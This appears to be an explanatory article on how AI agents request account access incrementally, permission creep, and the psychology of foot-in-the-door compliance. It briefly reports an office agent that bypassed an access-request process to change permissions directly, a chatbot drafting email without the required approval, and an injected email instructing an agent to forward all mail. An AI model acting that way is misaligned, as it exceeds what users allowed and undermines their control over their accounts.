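# Foot-in-the-door compliance and permission creep in granting access to AI agents

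## Asking an AI agent's user for access one step at a time

An AI agent is a program that takes actions for a person, using that person's accounts. For example, an agent can sign in to a service and cancel a subscription, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. An agent combines a large language model, the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT, with ordinary non-AI software that lets the model use tools such as a mail service, a web browser or a file system. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term for this combination of a model and the software that runs its tools.

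An agent can't sign in to a user's accounts until the user gives it access. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* describes people giving these programs their email logins and credit card details and then telling them to get on with the job. The best-known recent example is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Sensor Tower, a market-intelligence firm, counted more than 2.5 million downloads in Muse's first weeks. Meta's staff had been using it since early that year. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) recalls that they had never before trusted an unsupervised program with their mail, their calendars and a command line, and admits that things sometimes went wrong.

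In Global News' *Meta's AI agent Muse is stirring growing privacy fears. What to know* (2026), Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says that the more people want agents to accomplish, the more of their data they have to open up. Most people start with small tasks, so agents tend to request access one step at a time.

### Grants, and how long they last

A *grant* is a user's decision to let a program read certain data or take certain actions. Its *scope* is the data and actions it covers. Many online services use a standard called OAuth to let an outside program into an account without the account's password. OAuth writes scopes as short labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a data service with separate labels for reading data, writing it, exporting it to external systems and changing the agent's configuration. An agent that only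 produces reports might hold just two labels, one for reading data and one for running analyses.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes grants from approvals. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions, while an approval is an explicit confirmation that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant. For example, "You may send email for me" is a grant, and "Yes, send this one" is an approval.

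A *standing permission* is a grant that stays in force after the task that prompted it. Computing has long had a way to avoid this. As *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out, the sudo command on Unix systems raises a user's privileges for a specific task without raising them permanently. Agents do not always work that way. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents, including Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Once a user had let Cowork read or delete the files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when the user reopened them. As far as the two could tell, the user could end the permission only through the operating system's own controls, where those exist, or by removing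 the app.

*Incremental authorization* means asking for each permission when the program first needs it instead of asking for all of them at the start. Smartphones mostly work this way now. For example, a map app asks for the phone's location the first time it wants to show it. The older approach was to ask for everything in a single list at installation. According to *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), neither approach suits agents well. Asking at installation requires knowing beforehand what the program will need, but an agent works out its steps only once it has a task. Asking at the moment of use works for an app that needs only a few resources, but an agent may need several pieces of personal data to answer one query, and a prompt for each of them wears the user out. Still, there is a good engineering reason to ask in steps, because an agent that requested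 everything on the first day would request a good deal of access it might never use.

*Auto-approve* is a setting that lets an agent act without asking the user each time. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has a version called trust-all-tools. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) explain that when a user asked Kiro to fix a failing test, it used to ask for approval to run the tests, then to edit the file, then to run the tests again. Each prompt made sense by itself, but after enough of them, many users turned the prompts off altogether.

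### An assistant that asks five times

Suppose that a user installs an assistant to keep track of her appointments. Over the next few weeks it makes five requests, each at the point where some task calls for it:

1. to read her calendar, so that it can warn her of clashes;
2. to read her email, because half of her appointments arrive there;
3. to send email, so that it can answer the people who wrote;
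4. to use a saved payment card, when she wants a train ticket to one of the meetings;
5. to act without asking, since by now she has confirmed dozens of its drafts and bookings.

Meta's Muse, which is already on the market, comes close to this. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and the agent may ask for more permissions later. For many tasks, users can also choose whether it may proceed without asking each time, and for how long. Muse doesn't reach the fifth step for purchases, because Meta requires the user to approve each one. Users can also limit a permission to one task, one service, one transaction or a period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The assistant in the example is less restricted than Muse, because all its permissions are standing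 ones and the last covers the card.

### Access, autonomy and account privileges

Between them, the five requests expand the agent's access, autonomy, and account privileges. *Access* is what the agent can reach, here the calendar, the mailbox, the card, and the tools for using them. *Autonomy* is what it may do without asking. *Account privileges* determine whose authority it acts under. Any one of these can grow while the other two stay the same, so a user who watches only one can miss a large change in another.

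The second request widens only the assistant's access. The assistant can now see the mailbox as well as the calendar, but it still checks with her before doing anything with what it finds. The fifth request removes her confirmation from actions the assistant could already perform, and adds no new data or tools. Autonomy can even shift when the user hasn't changed the setting. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", the middle of its three options, and it created an email draft without asking them. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

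Account privileges are the easiest of the three to overlook, since the screen can look the same whichever account is in use. The assistant might read the calendar as a guest, through its own account after the user has shared the calendar with it, or it might sign in as her. It sees the same events and asks before acting either way, but when signed in as her, it acts with her authority toward every person and service that trusts her account. Meta says Muse can see only what its user can see on Facebook and Instagram, which is a limit of this kind, and it is looser for users who can see more.

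At work, an agent's access can grow without anyone requesting it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) recommends letting an employee's assistant inherit the employee's rights to documents, so that the organisation doesn't have to write its rules twice. This is sensible, but it also means that when a promotion gives the employee more rights, the assistant gets them too, without a new request. A shared administrator account is worse. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request within seconds and tried to change the permission directly. If the agent were using an administrator's account, such an attempt could succeed, and the log would show a service account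 instead of the person who wanted the change. The article recommends recording exactly what the person confirmed, so that the approval covers "one request, not a role".

Each grant can also increase the risk from earlier ones. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, warns in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that access to an inbox can lead to access to other accounts, because banks and shops send password resets there. Bhargava's company sells security products, so he has a reason to sound alarmed, but Meta evidently takes the risk seriously too, since it says that Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox. Bhargava also describes an attack in which an incoming message tells the agent to forward every email to a stranger, and the agent obeys because it can't tell that text from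 its user's wishes. An assistant with only the second grant, to read, cannot forward anything until it receives the third.

Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, so reading and sending call for separate decisions. But the consequences of each decision depend on the others. The third request appears on the screen as a question about sending email, but granting it lets a program that already reads everything send email too. A user who weighs only the new permission overlooks the existing access that makes it risky.

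### The total that nobody decided on

*Permission creep* is the gradual growth of a program's permissions without anyone deciding what the total should be. Microsoft (2026) describes a common workplace case. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick and the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of redesigning the role, people grant broader access than they intended. Microsoft calls this process "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited". No one deceives anyone, and someone with the authority to grant access agrees to each step.

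The user with the assistant is in the same position. She has made five decisions, each with a reason she could give, but has never faced a single request to read all her mail, write to anyone in her name, spend her money and do all of it without checking with her. The question is whether asking in steps leads users to grant a set of permissions they would have refused in one request. Testing this requires comparing similar people, because someone who has already answered one version can't give a fresh answer to the other. Some users would receive the five requests in turn, while a control group would receive one request that names all five permissions. If clearly more people in the stepwise group ended up granting the full set, the steps would have made the difference.

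There are good reasons to expect users to grant an AI agent more access when it asks one step at a time. Psychologists have known since experiments in 1966 of a *foot-in-the-door effect*, in which people who first get a small request agree to a larger one more often than people who get only the larger one. For an AI agent, the small request might be access to a calendar. Each prompt also shows only the new permission, so the user has to remember the earlier ones and how the new one changes what they allow. Meta's executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve reflexively. This is *habituation*, in which people pay less attention to a prompt as they see it repeatedly, and it can happen even if the first approval didn't change the user's attitude. Habituation and the foot-in-the-door effect leave the same set of permissions, so telling them apart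 takes some care.

The case for answering no is just as easy to make, because the user learns about the assistant between requests. She sees whether it reads her calendar correctly before it asks for her mail, and whether its drafts are any good before it asks to send them. If she would have refused the whole package on the first day but accepts it two months later, the most likely explanation may be that she now knows more, which would make her first-day refusal the less informed answer. Axios linked the question of whether ordinary consumers will grant an agent progressively more access to whether Muse can prove useful enough to make the risk worthwhile.

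Asking in steps also gives the user more chances to refuse. She can deny access to her card and still grant access to her calendar, whereas a single take-it-or-leave-it request would make her give up the calendar to protect the card. But people may not refuse a large request just because it comes all at once. A user who wants to start using a program may quickly agree to a long list of permissions at installation, before she knows what the program does. In that case, asking in steps would lead her to grant less access in total than asking once.

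It is hard to tell from ordinary usage whether users grant more access when an agent asks one step at a time. In one week of interactive sessions with Kiro's command-line tool, users approved 97.1% of the agent's requests. The rate could be that high because people had stopped reading the prompts or because the agent mostly asked for reasonable things. In the same week, 13.4% of sessions began with trust-all-tools already on, so some users do approve everything at once. But Giri and Raina trace that choice to weariness with earlier prompts, so it is weak evidence of how users would respond to a single large request if they had not already faced many small ones. Letting a coding tool run commands in a project is also weak evidence of whether someone would let an assistant write to her friends and spend from her card.

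## The foot-in-the-door effect and its size

Unlike usage data, an experiment can show how a small first request affects later answers, because the experimenter randomly chooses who gets that request. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then differ only in whether they got it. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, psychologists at Stanford University, ran the first well-known experiments of this kind in Palo Alto, California, and published them in 1966 as *Compliance Without Pressure*.

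Later researchers have mostly kept the design. One group gets a small request and, some time afterwards, a larger one called the *target request*. The *target-only control* group gets only the target request. Neither group hears both requests at once, so this design does not provide the comparison needed for the five-step assistant.

### The 1966 experiments

In their first experiment, Freedman and Fraser picked housewives at random from the telephone directory and reported results for four groups of 36. The caller said he was from the "California Consumers' Group". He asked the first group to answer a few questions about the soaps they used at home, and put the questions to those who agreed. He made the same request to the second group, but told the women who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would contact them if he needed them. He described the organisation and its survey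 to the third group without requesting anything. Three days later, these three groups got a second call, and the fourth group, a control, got its only call. The caller asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products.

In the second experiment, researchers visited every third or fourth home on blocks in several neighbourhoods and made one of four small requests. They asked residents either to put a three-inch sign in a window or to sign a petition to California's senators, and each request was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who didn't know which request each resident had received, visited these homes and a control group. They asked to put a large, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would have hidden most of the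 front of the house.

| First contact | People | Agreed to the target request |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: a team of men in the home** | | |
| Request to answer a survey, then the survey | 36 | 52.8% |
| Request to answer a survey that never came | 36 | 33.3% |
| Description of the organisation, no request | 36 | 27.8% |
| None (control) | 36 | 22.2% |
| **Experiment 2: a large safe-driving sign** | | |
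| Small safe-driving sign | 25 | 76.0% |
| Safe-driving petition | 23 | 47.8% |
| Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 47.6% |
| "Keep California Beautiful" petition | 19 | 47.4% |
| None (control) | 24 | 16.7% |

The two middle groups in the first experiment test simpler explanations for the result. Women might let the men in because they had already heard of the organisation, or because they had already said yes to it once. Both groups agreed a little more often than the controls, but with only 36 women in each, chance could easily account for the difference. Freedman and Fraser concluded that mere contact wasn't enough and that carrying out the small request was what mattered. The evidence for that conclusion is rather weak. Nineteen women agreed after answering the survey and twelve after only agreeing to answer it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time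 in ten. The gap between the survey group and the controls, 19 women against 8, is much less likely to be due to chance, but the plausible range for the true difference is still wide, from about 9 to about 52 percentage points.

The lawn-sign experiment made the effect famous. One in six controls agreed to the sign, compared with three in four residents whose first request matched it in both issue and task. The results for the other three groups are more surprising. For example, residents who had only been asked to sign a petition about the beauty of California agreed to the driving sign nearly three times as often as the controls. A different person had made that first request two weeks earlier, so familiarity with the asker can't explain the increase.

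The percentages from the second experiment are less certain than they look because the researchers assigned whole blocks to each condition instead of single homes. Neighbours resemble each other and talk to each other, so the 112 households provide less information than 112 independent decisions would. If everyone on one street happens to dislike lawn signs, their refusals are closer to one decision than to several, but the analysis counts each one separately.

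### Counting the people who refused

Freedman and Fraser's percentages include everyone who got the first request, even those who turned it down. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper for psychology teachers, treats this as surprising, since people usually describe the effect as happening to those who agreed to the small request. In the first experiment, about a third of the women who got the request about soaps refused it, and none of them later agreed to let the men in.

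Leaving out the women who refused the survey questions would bias the comparison, even though they never took the first step. Of the 36 women in the survey group, about 24 agreed to answer, and 19 of those, or 79%, later agreed to the visit. Comparing that 79% with the control group's 22% would make the effect look like 57 points instead of 31, because it would drop the least cooperative women from only one group. The control group presumably contains about a dozen such women too, but they can't be identified because nobody asked the controls about soap.

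We can fairly estimate the effect among the women who agreed to the first request if we assume that those who refused to talk about soap would have refused the visit anyway, and that the same is true of their counterparts in the control group. Then all eight controls who agreed to the visit belong to the two thirds who would have answered the survey. About 33% of that two thirds agreed to the visit without any first request, compared with 79% of the women who had agreed to one. Macmillan Learning notes that the percentages in the paper understate how often women agreed after a first yes, but that the relative differences between groups are still meaningful. In this calculation, the ratio between the two groups is about 2.4 whether we count all the women or only the cooperative ones.

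The assumption could be wrong, because someone who has refused once may find it easier to refuse again. The small request would then put off some people who would have agreed to the target request if they had heard it first. Counting everyone includes any such losses in the total.

A company choosing between ways to ask for access needs the figure for everyone, since it will put the first request to all its users and some will refuse. The user in the five-step example has already let her assistant read her calendar by the time it asks to read her email. The larger figure, for people who agreed to the first request, is therefore closer to her case.

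For the lawn sign, nobody can calculate the effect on just the residents who agreed to the first request, because Freedman and Fraser didn't report how many agreed. They reported only that the rate didn't differ much between the four groups. Some later accounts claim that nearly everyone agreed, but Macmillan Learning could find no basis for this in the paper. If many residents refused, the effect on those who agreed was larger than the table shows.

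### What later experiments add up to

Many other researchers have since tested the technique with different requests and settings. A meta-analysis pools such studies to estimate their average effect, which in this field is usually reported as a correlation, *r*. An *r* of 0 means that people who first received a small request agreed to the target request as often as those who didn't. An *r* of 1 means that everyone in the first group agreed and nobody in the second did, and a negative *r* means that the small request reduced agreement. On this scale, the effect was about .32 for Freedman and Fraser's survey group and about .59 for the residents first asked about the small safe-driving sign, each compared with controls.

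Later results were much smaller. The meta-analyses published between 1983 and 1986 put the effect between *r* = .09 and *r* = .17. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) reported the highest figure in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* and called the effect small "even under optimal conditions", which included a request that served other people or a good cause. If 28% of people agree to a target request made on its own, an *r* of .09 would raise that to about 36%, and an *r* of .17 to about 44%.

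Jerry Burger's *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999) is the best-known summary of research on the effect. Among participants who had carried out the first request, 41.49% agreed to the target request, compared with 28.25% of the controls. The difference of about 13 percentage points corresponds to an *r* of roughly .14, which is within the range found by earlier reviews. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviews draw on many of the same experiments.

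Burger also reported an "odds ratio" of 1.47, but this figure is the ratio of the two groups' compliance percentages (41.49 divided by 28.25). Odds compare the people who agreed with the people who refused. The group that had carried out a first request had 0.71 acceptances for every refusal (41.49 divided by 58.51), and the control group had 0.39 (28.25 divided by 71.75), so the odds ratio is about 1.80. Someone who took 1.47 for a true odds ratio and applied it to the control group's 28% would expect only about 37% of the other group to agree, which underestimates the difference between the groups by more than a third.

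Burger's way of combining the studies is a bigger worry. He added up the raw counts, putting everyone who had carried out a first request in any of the experiments into one group and all the controls into another. Two invented experiments show how this can create a false effect. In the first, the target request is easy, and 80% of people accept it whether or not they have had a small request first. There are 100 people in the two-request group and 50 controls. In the second, the target request is hard, and 20% accept it either way. There are 50 people in the two-request group and 100 controls. The small request makes no difference in either experiment, but adding up the counts gives 90 acceptances among the 150 people who got two requests (60%) and 60 among the 150 controls (40%). The 20-point difference appears only because more of the two-request group faced the easy request. Statisticians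 call this Simpson's paradox. With the group sizes reversed, it could hide a real effect.

Pooling totals across experiments is most likely to distort the effect when the groups are unequal. They often are in this field, because an experimenter can compare several versions of the first request with one control group. In the lawn-sign experiment, 88 people got a first request and 24 did not. The standard remedy is to calculate the effect within each experiment, where everyone faced the same target request, and then average the effects. This also shows how much the results vary between experiments, which pooled totals hide. Burger's method could have made his 13-point difference too large or too small. His result is close to those of the earlier meta-analyses, so the distortion probably wasn't enormous, but his two percentages look more precise than they are.

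The average also covers some experiments where the technique didn't work. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, a paper on blood donation, notes that researchers have not consistently replicated the finding that a freely chosen first act leads to a second. It also describes an opposite result, *slacktivism*, in which people who make a small gesture of support, such as wearing a ribbon or liking a post, do less afterwards. If some small requests raise later agreement and others lower it, a modest average may describe few of the situations it was calculated from.

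### The survey again, in Poland and Ukraine

Most later experiments changed the requests, so they tested the general idea but not Freedman and Fraser's own result. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003, making a small request first raised agreement in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it made no significant difference in either country. Compliance also fell between the two dates. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski remark that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the one in the 1966 paper.

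These results may mean that the effect was once real but has faded. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski attribute their findings to the procedure's high ecological validity, meaning its resemblance to everyday situations. If so, people's answers would change as everyday life changed. A call from a stranger who wants to send several men through one's cupboards surely sounds different now than it did in 1966. Macmillan Learning asks what woman anywhere would agree to it today, and suggests that researchers may learn more from new experiments with different requests than from exact copies of the old one.

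The request itself may be the problem. If hardly anyone will let the men in, an earlier request has very little agreement to build on, and even a technique that works well elsewhere will seem to do nothing. A fairer test would use a target request that a quarter or a third of people accept. Compliance also hasn't dropped in every replication. When other researchers repeated the 1975 experiment behind door-in-the-face, a related technique, on another continent some 45 years later, overall compliance was about as high as in the original.

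A non-significant result also doesn't show that the effect is zero, especially in a small experiment. If the true effect is Burger's 13 points, an experiment the size of the original, with 36 people in each group, has only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 200 people in each group. Similarly, a significant result in Ukraine and a non-significant one in Poland don't by themselves show that Ukrainians and Poles responded differently, since the effects measured in the two countries may have been fairly close.

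So the replication is good evidence against an effect close to the original 31 points for a request of this kind, but weaker evidence against an average effect of about 10 points.

### Results that never reached a journal

Every published average may be too high, because experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. Psychologists were slow to see how much this matters. According to Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025), meta-analyses had suggested that false positives were rare and that replications failed mostly because their samples were too small. One meta-analysis in a leading journal even supported the existence of paranormal phenomena. When psychologists began repeating published experiments directly, an alarming number of the replications failed.

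Selective publication exaggerates the effect more when experiments are small. If 10 of 36 controls agree to a target request, at least 19 of the 36 people in the other group must agree for the difference to reach the usual level of significance. That is a gap of 25 percentage points, almost twice Burger's average. If journals had accepted only significant results from experiments of this size, the published average would be at least 25 points even if the true effect were 5. The actual averages are well below that, so journals must also have published many weak or null results, or larger experiments.

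Publication bias may still have been considerable. The meta-analyses of the 1980s and Burger's review predate most of the methods psychologists now use to correct for missing studies. In simulations, these methods perform very well or very badly depending on the circumstances, but a large gap between the raw and corrected averages would at least be a warning of bias.

More recent estimates exist for a related technique, door-in-the-face, in which the requester makes a request so large that most people refuse it, then a smaller one. In 1984, Dillard and colleagues found it about as strong as foot-in-the-door, with an *r* of .15 under the best conditions. *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) reports an *r* of .14 for what people said they would do, over 89 comparisons, and .08 for what they actually did, over 53. The effect on spoken agreement has not faded over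 the years, and the effect on behaviour has grown. These results don't prove anything about foot-in-the-door, which starts with a yes rather than a refusal, but they show that an effect this modest can last and that people agree to more than they carry out.

Freedman and Fraser also recorded verbal agreement, and someone who says yes on the telephone can still back out when the men arrive. Approving a permission prompt takes as little effort as saying yes, but it gives the program access immediately. So it isn't obvious whether the figure for verbal agreement or the lower one for actual behavior better predicts how users respond to a prompt.

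### How large an effect to expect

A new experiment today would probably find that a small first request adds roughly 5 to 10 percentage points to the rate of agreement, if a quarter to a third of people would agree without it. This estimate is a judgement based on the 13 points in Burger's review and the 8 to 16 that the earlier meta-analyses imply, lowered to account for missing studies and the 2013 results from Poland and Ukraine. For any particular request, the effect could plausibly be zero, or 20 points if the two requests are very similar, as they were for the residents first asked about a small sign with the same message.

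Another reason to guess low for AI agents is that Dillard and colleagues found the technique needed a prosocial topic, and a user who lets an assistant into her email is mostly doing herself a favour. The experiments also contain only one small request before the large one, while the assistant in the example makes four before it asks to act without confirmation. They therefore don't show whether the effect builds up over several requests, and multiplying the two-step figure by four would be a guess.

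An experimenter would need nearly 700 people in each group, about twenty times as many as Freedman and Fraser had, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small (a rise from 28% to 35%). A company with a popular app could recruit that many in an afternoon.

An effect of this size would also be easy for users to overlook. If agreement rises by 7 points and the small request puts nobody off, then out of every 100 people who get the small request first, 28 would have agreed to the target request anyway, 65 still refuse it, and only 7 change their answer. But a company that asks a million users would get 70,000 more grants than if it had made the larger request alone.

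## Why an earlier yes changes a later answer

Psychologists disagree about why a small first request would change the answers of about 7 people in 100. The disagreement matters in practice because each explanation implies different conditions under which the effect should grow, vanish or reverse. In his 1999 review, Burger described six processes: self-perception, reciprocity and reactance (which he paired), conformity, consistency, attribution, and commitment. He argued that several can operate at once and that some reduce agreement, which would explain why the same technique works well in one experiment and backfires in another.

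### Self-perception and attribution

Psychologists most often explain the effect by self-perception. Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing their own behavior. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) gives the example of a woman who watches soap operas every day and may conclude that she likes them, just as her husband would infer it from watching her. Similarly, someone who signs a stranger's petition without pressure or payment may start to see herself as a person who supports good causes. Agreeing to put a large sign in her yard would then fit that view.

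The reasoning works only if she believes she said yes because of her own character. Psychologists call this step *attribution*, deciding what caused an action. If the yes has an obvious outside cause, she has no need to look for one in herself, and the first yes should have less influence on her next answer.

Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir tested this in 1979 by telephoning people and asking them to take part in a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those not offered money, 64.3% agreed, compared with 33.3% of those offered money and 45% of controls who got only the longer request. These results fit the theory, but they also have a simpler explanation. People who had earned $1.50 for five minutes may have thought 25 minutes for no pay was a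 bad deal.

Seymour Uranowitz's 1975 experiment avoids that problem because he paid nobody. He asked women in supermarkets to watch his shopping bag while he looked for a lost wallet or a lost dollar bill. Shortly afterwards, each woman saw a parcel fall out of another man's bag. Of those who had watched the bag during the search for the dollar, 80% told the man, compared with 45% of those who had watched it during the search for the wallet and 35% of women who hadn't watched a bag. Almost anyone would help a man who has lost his wallet, so the women who did had less reason to think of themselves as especially helpful.

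A direct test of the self-perception explanation has to check whether a small request changes how people see themselves, and whether the people who changed then agree to the large request. Donald Gorassini and James Olson ran such a test in 1995. They asked participants for 5 to 10 minutes of help preparing an experiment, had them rate their own altruism, and then asked them to take part in a long experiment. The first request raised both the altruism ratings and the rate of agreement, as the explanation predicts. But the participants who now saw themselves as more altruistic were no more likely to agree than the controls. The extra agreement came from people whose view of themselves hadn't changed.

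One later study did find the link. Jerry Burger and David Caldwell (2003) had an actor, posing as another participant, ask people to write a short statement in support of the homeless. Those who wrote one rated themselves as more altruistic, and the ratings predicted who would agree, several days later, to join a campaign for the homeless. In *People in a freezer*, Dolinski (2009) suspects that the questionnaire itself may have produced the result, because rating their altruism right after a kind act leads people to examine themselves when they otherwise wouldn't.

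Dolinski's main objection is that the theory seems to ignore the other requests people answer between the two in an experiment, which are several days apart in most studies. He had twelve students keep a diary of the requests they received over four days. They recorded an average of 9.3 a day and agreed to 76% of them. Another twelve, who sent a text message after every request, reported 11.8 a day and agreed to 62%. If each answer changed a person's view of herself, that view would swing back and forth several times a day, yet other studies find that it is fairly stable.

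The sample was small, with twenty-four students at one Polish university, but the argument depends only on people getting many requests, which hardly anyone would dispute. Its assumption that all requests count equally is more doubtful. Telling a stranger the time probably doesn't affect how someone sees herself, but keeping a safe-driving sign in her window might. Dolinski replies that nine of the twelve students with diaries were asked at least once to fill in a questionnaire or survey, the kind of request that many of the experiments use.

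In his later book, Dolinski suggests a version of self-perception that avoids the objection. People may do small favours almost automatically, without drawing any conclusion about themselves. When a harder request makes them stop and think, they recall having agreed to something similar and ask what that implies about them. The earlier yes therefore matters only if it comes to mind. If this is right, an AI agent could strengthen the effect by mentioning earlier grants in a new prompt, for example "You already let me read your calendar". This is an inference, and the same reminder would also help a careful user keep track of what she has allowed.

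### Consistency and conformity

A person may want to act consistently without drawing any conclusion about her character. To test whether this wish explains the effect, Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom (1995) first measured how much people cared about being consistent. They then asked some of them to answer three quick questions about television, and asked everyone to fill in a 50-item questionnaire. Among people who cared a lot about consistency, 66% of those who had received the earlier request agreed to the longer questionnaire, compared with 50% of those who hadn't. Among the others, the figures were 68% and 71%.

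This is weaker evidence for consistency than researchers often assume. The two groups of consistent people had only 50 and 54 members, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as theirs about one time in ten. The small request also raised consistent people's willingness only to the level of people who cared less about consistency, who agreed just as readily without a first request.

Conformity means adjusting one's behaviour to what other people do or expect. A first request may make the next one of its kind seem more normal. Mary Harris made a similar argument in 1972, that agreeing to help once makes people more aware of the general rule that people should help each other. This explanation doesn't require people to see themselves differently.

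Robert Rittle (1981) found some indirect evidence for this kind of change. On their way to his laboratory, some participants met a child struggling with a vending machine, and nearly all helped. They then rated themselves as barely more altruistic than other participants did, but they were clearly less worried that helping a stranger could lead to trouble. The main weakness, as Dolinski notes, is that most participants helped before the child asked, so there wasn't really a first request. Still, a user who lets an assistant read her calendar and suffers no harm may likewise become less worried about the next grant, although one harmless grant is a small amount of experience.

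### When the same requester comes straight back

Reciprocity and reactance should both make the foot-in-the-door technique less effective. People expect favours to go in both directions, so someone who has just done one for a stranger may feel it isn't her turn to do another. *Reactance* is the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom to choose, and a stranger who gets a yes and immediately asks for more is applying that pressure. Both feelings should be strongest when the same person makes the second request right away.

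Burger's figures are consistent with this. He found 24 studies in which the same person made the second request immediately and for a different task. Across them, 34.42% of people agreed after a small first request, compared with 28.43% of controls. But in half of the studies, people who had received the first request agreed less often than controls, so the 6-point average difference does not predict what will happen in any one case.

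In an experiment reported in *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999), people who had agreed to a small request got a larger one either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone else. Only those asked again immediately by the same person agreed less often than the controls (7.0% compared with 27.0%). When the same person waited two days, 62.5% agreed. Agreement was also higher than in the control group when someone else made the larger request, with or without a delay.

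Only people who had agreed to the small request received the large one, so the 62.5% may be too high, as explained earlier. The drop to 7.0% is more striking because it occurred despite any upward bias from this selection.

Alice Tybout, Brian Sternthal and Bobby Calder (1983) offered an explanation for why the time between requests matters. Someone who gets a second request is more likely to agree if she thinks about her own earlier behaviour ("I agreed last time") and less likely to if she thinks about the requester's ("now he wants more"). After a few days, the requester's escalation is less obvious.

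An experiment by Dolinski in student dormitories supports the idea that people who agree to one request are more likely to agree to another if it comes after a delay. He asked students for one of two about equally demanding favours to help a blind student, either filling in a half-hour survey or recording five pages of a textbook. He then asked for the other favour, either immediately or two or three days later. Of the students who agreed to the first favour, 60% agreed to the second when asked immediately and 76% after the delay. Of those who refused the first, 58% agreed to the second when asked immediately and 39% after the delay. The students gave their first answer before they knew when, or whether, another request would come, so the comparisons between immediate and delayed requests are between similar people.

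### Continuing a task

People who have begun a task often want to finish it. Burger calls this commitment, and it should raise agreement most when the second request continues the first. In studies with such requests, 53.28% of people agreed, compared with 27.86% of controls. This gap of about 25 points is nearly twice his overall average of 13. The first two rows of the following table come from Burger's review, and the last two come from the 1999 experiment.

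| Second request | After a first request | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Same requester, no delay, different task | 34.42% | 28.43% |
| Continues the first request | 53.28% | 27.86% |
| Same requester, at once | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| Same requester, two days later | 62.5% | 27.0% |

Burger's pooled percentages have the weakness discussed earlier, but it is somewhat reassuring that the control groups agreed to the second request at almost the same rate in both sets of studies (27.86% and 28.43%). On average, those requests were probably about equally hard to accept.

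The foot-in-the-door technique may also work without a delay between requests if the second request seems to continue the first. In 1978, Peter Reingen asked students a few questions about an organisation that fights heart disease, then immediately asked them to donate to it. Many more students donated than when he asked for money directly. The questions and the donation were different tasks, but they served the same cause, so asking for money would have seemed like a natural next step.

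### Predictions for permission prompts

None of these experiments used permission prompts, so the predictions here are inferences. The clearest prediction is about a request that continues the current task. Suppose the assistant from the earlier example is checking the week's appointments and asks to read the user's email because two of the invitations are there. She has already agreed to the job, and reading email is a way to finish it. Having granted calendar access should make her more likely to agree, even if she granted it only a minute ago.

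If a user has just granted email access and the assistant immediately asks to use her payment card for something unrelated, the earlier yes should make her little or no more likely to agree, and could easily make her less likely. She would probably be more receptive a few days later. If these predictions are right, incremental authorization asks for each permission when the user's commitment is strongest.

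An experimenter can have a different person make the later request, but an agent is always the same requester. When the phone's operating system opens its own window to ask whether an app may use the calendar, users might see the system as a different requester. Whether they do is unknown, and an experiment to find out would have to vary who appears to be asking.

If self-perception drives the foot-in-the-door effect, clearly explaining a request should weaken it. A user who lets an assistant read her email to find an invitation has an excellent practical reason to say yes, much like the women who helped the man with the lost wallet. She has no reason to conclude that she is the kind of person who trusts AI agents, so granting access should have little influence on her later answers. A vaguely explained request might have more influence. Clear explanations would not affect her commitment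 to the task, however.

The hardest case to predict is the assistant's request to act without asking. The request covers the same drafts and bookings the user has been confirming, but agreeing to it means giving up the chance to say no. Commitment would make her more likely to agree, and reactance would make her less likely. Agreeing also ends the prompts, a reward that the people in Burger's studies didn't get for complying.

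### Two techniques that look similar

Salespeople also use door-in-the-face, a sequence that starts with the larger request and can end in the same grant. For example, an assistant might ask on the first day to read and send all email, use a payment card, and act without confirmation. When the user refuses, it asks only to read her email. A log of her permissions would show the same email grant as if she had started by sharing her calendar, although she had refused a larger request.

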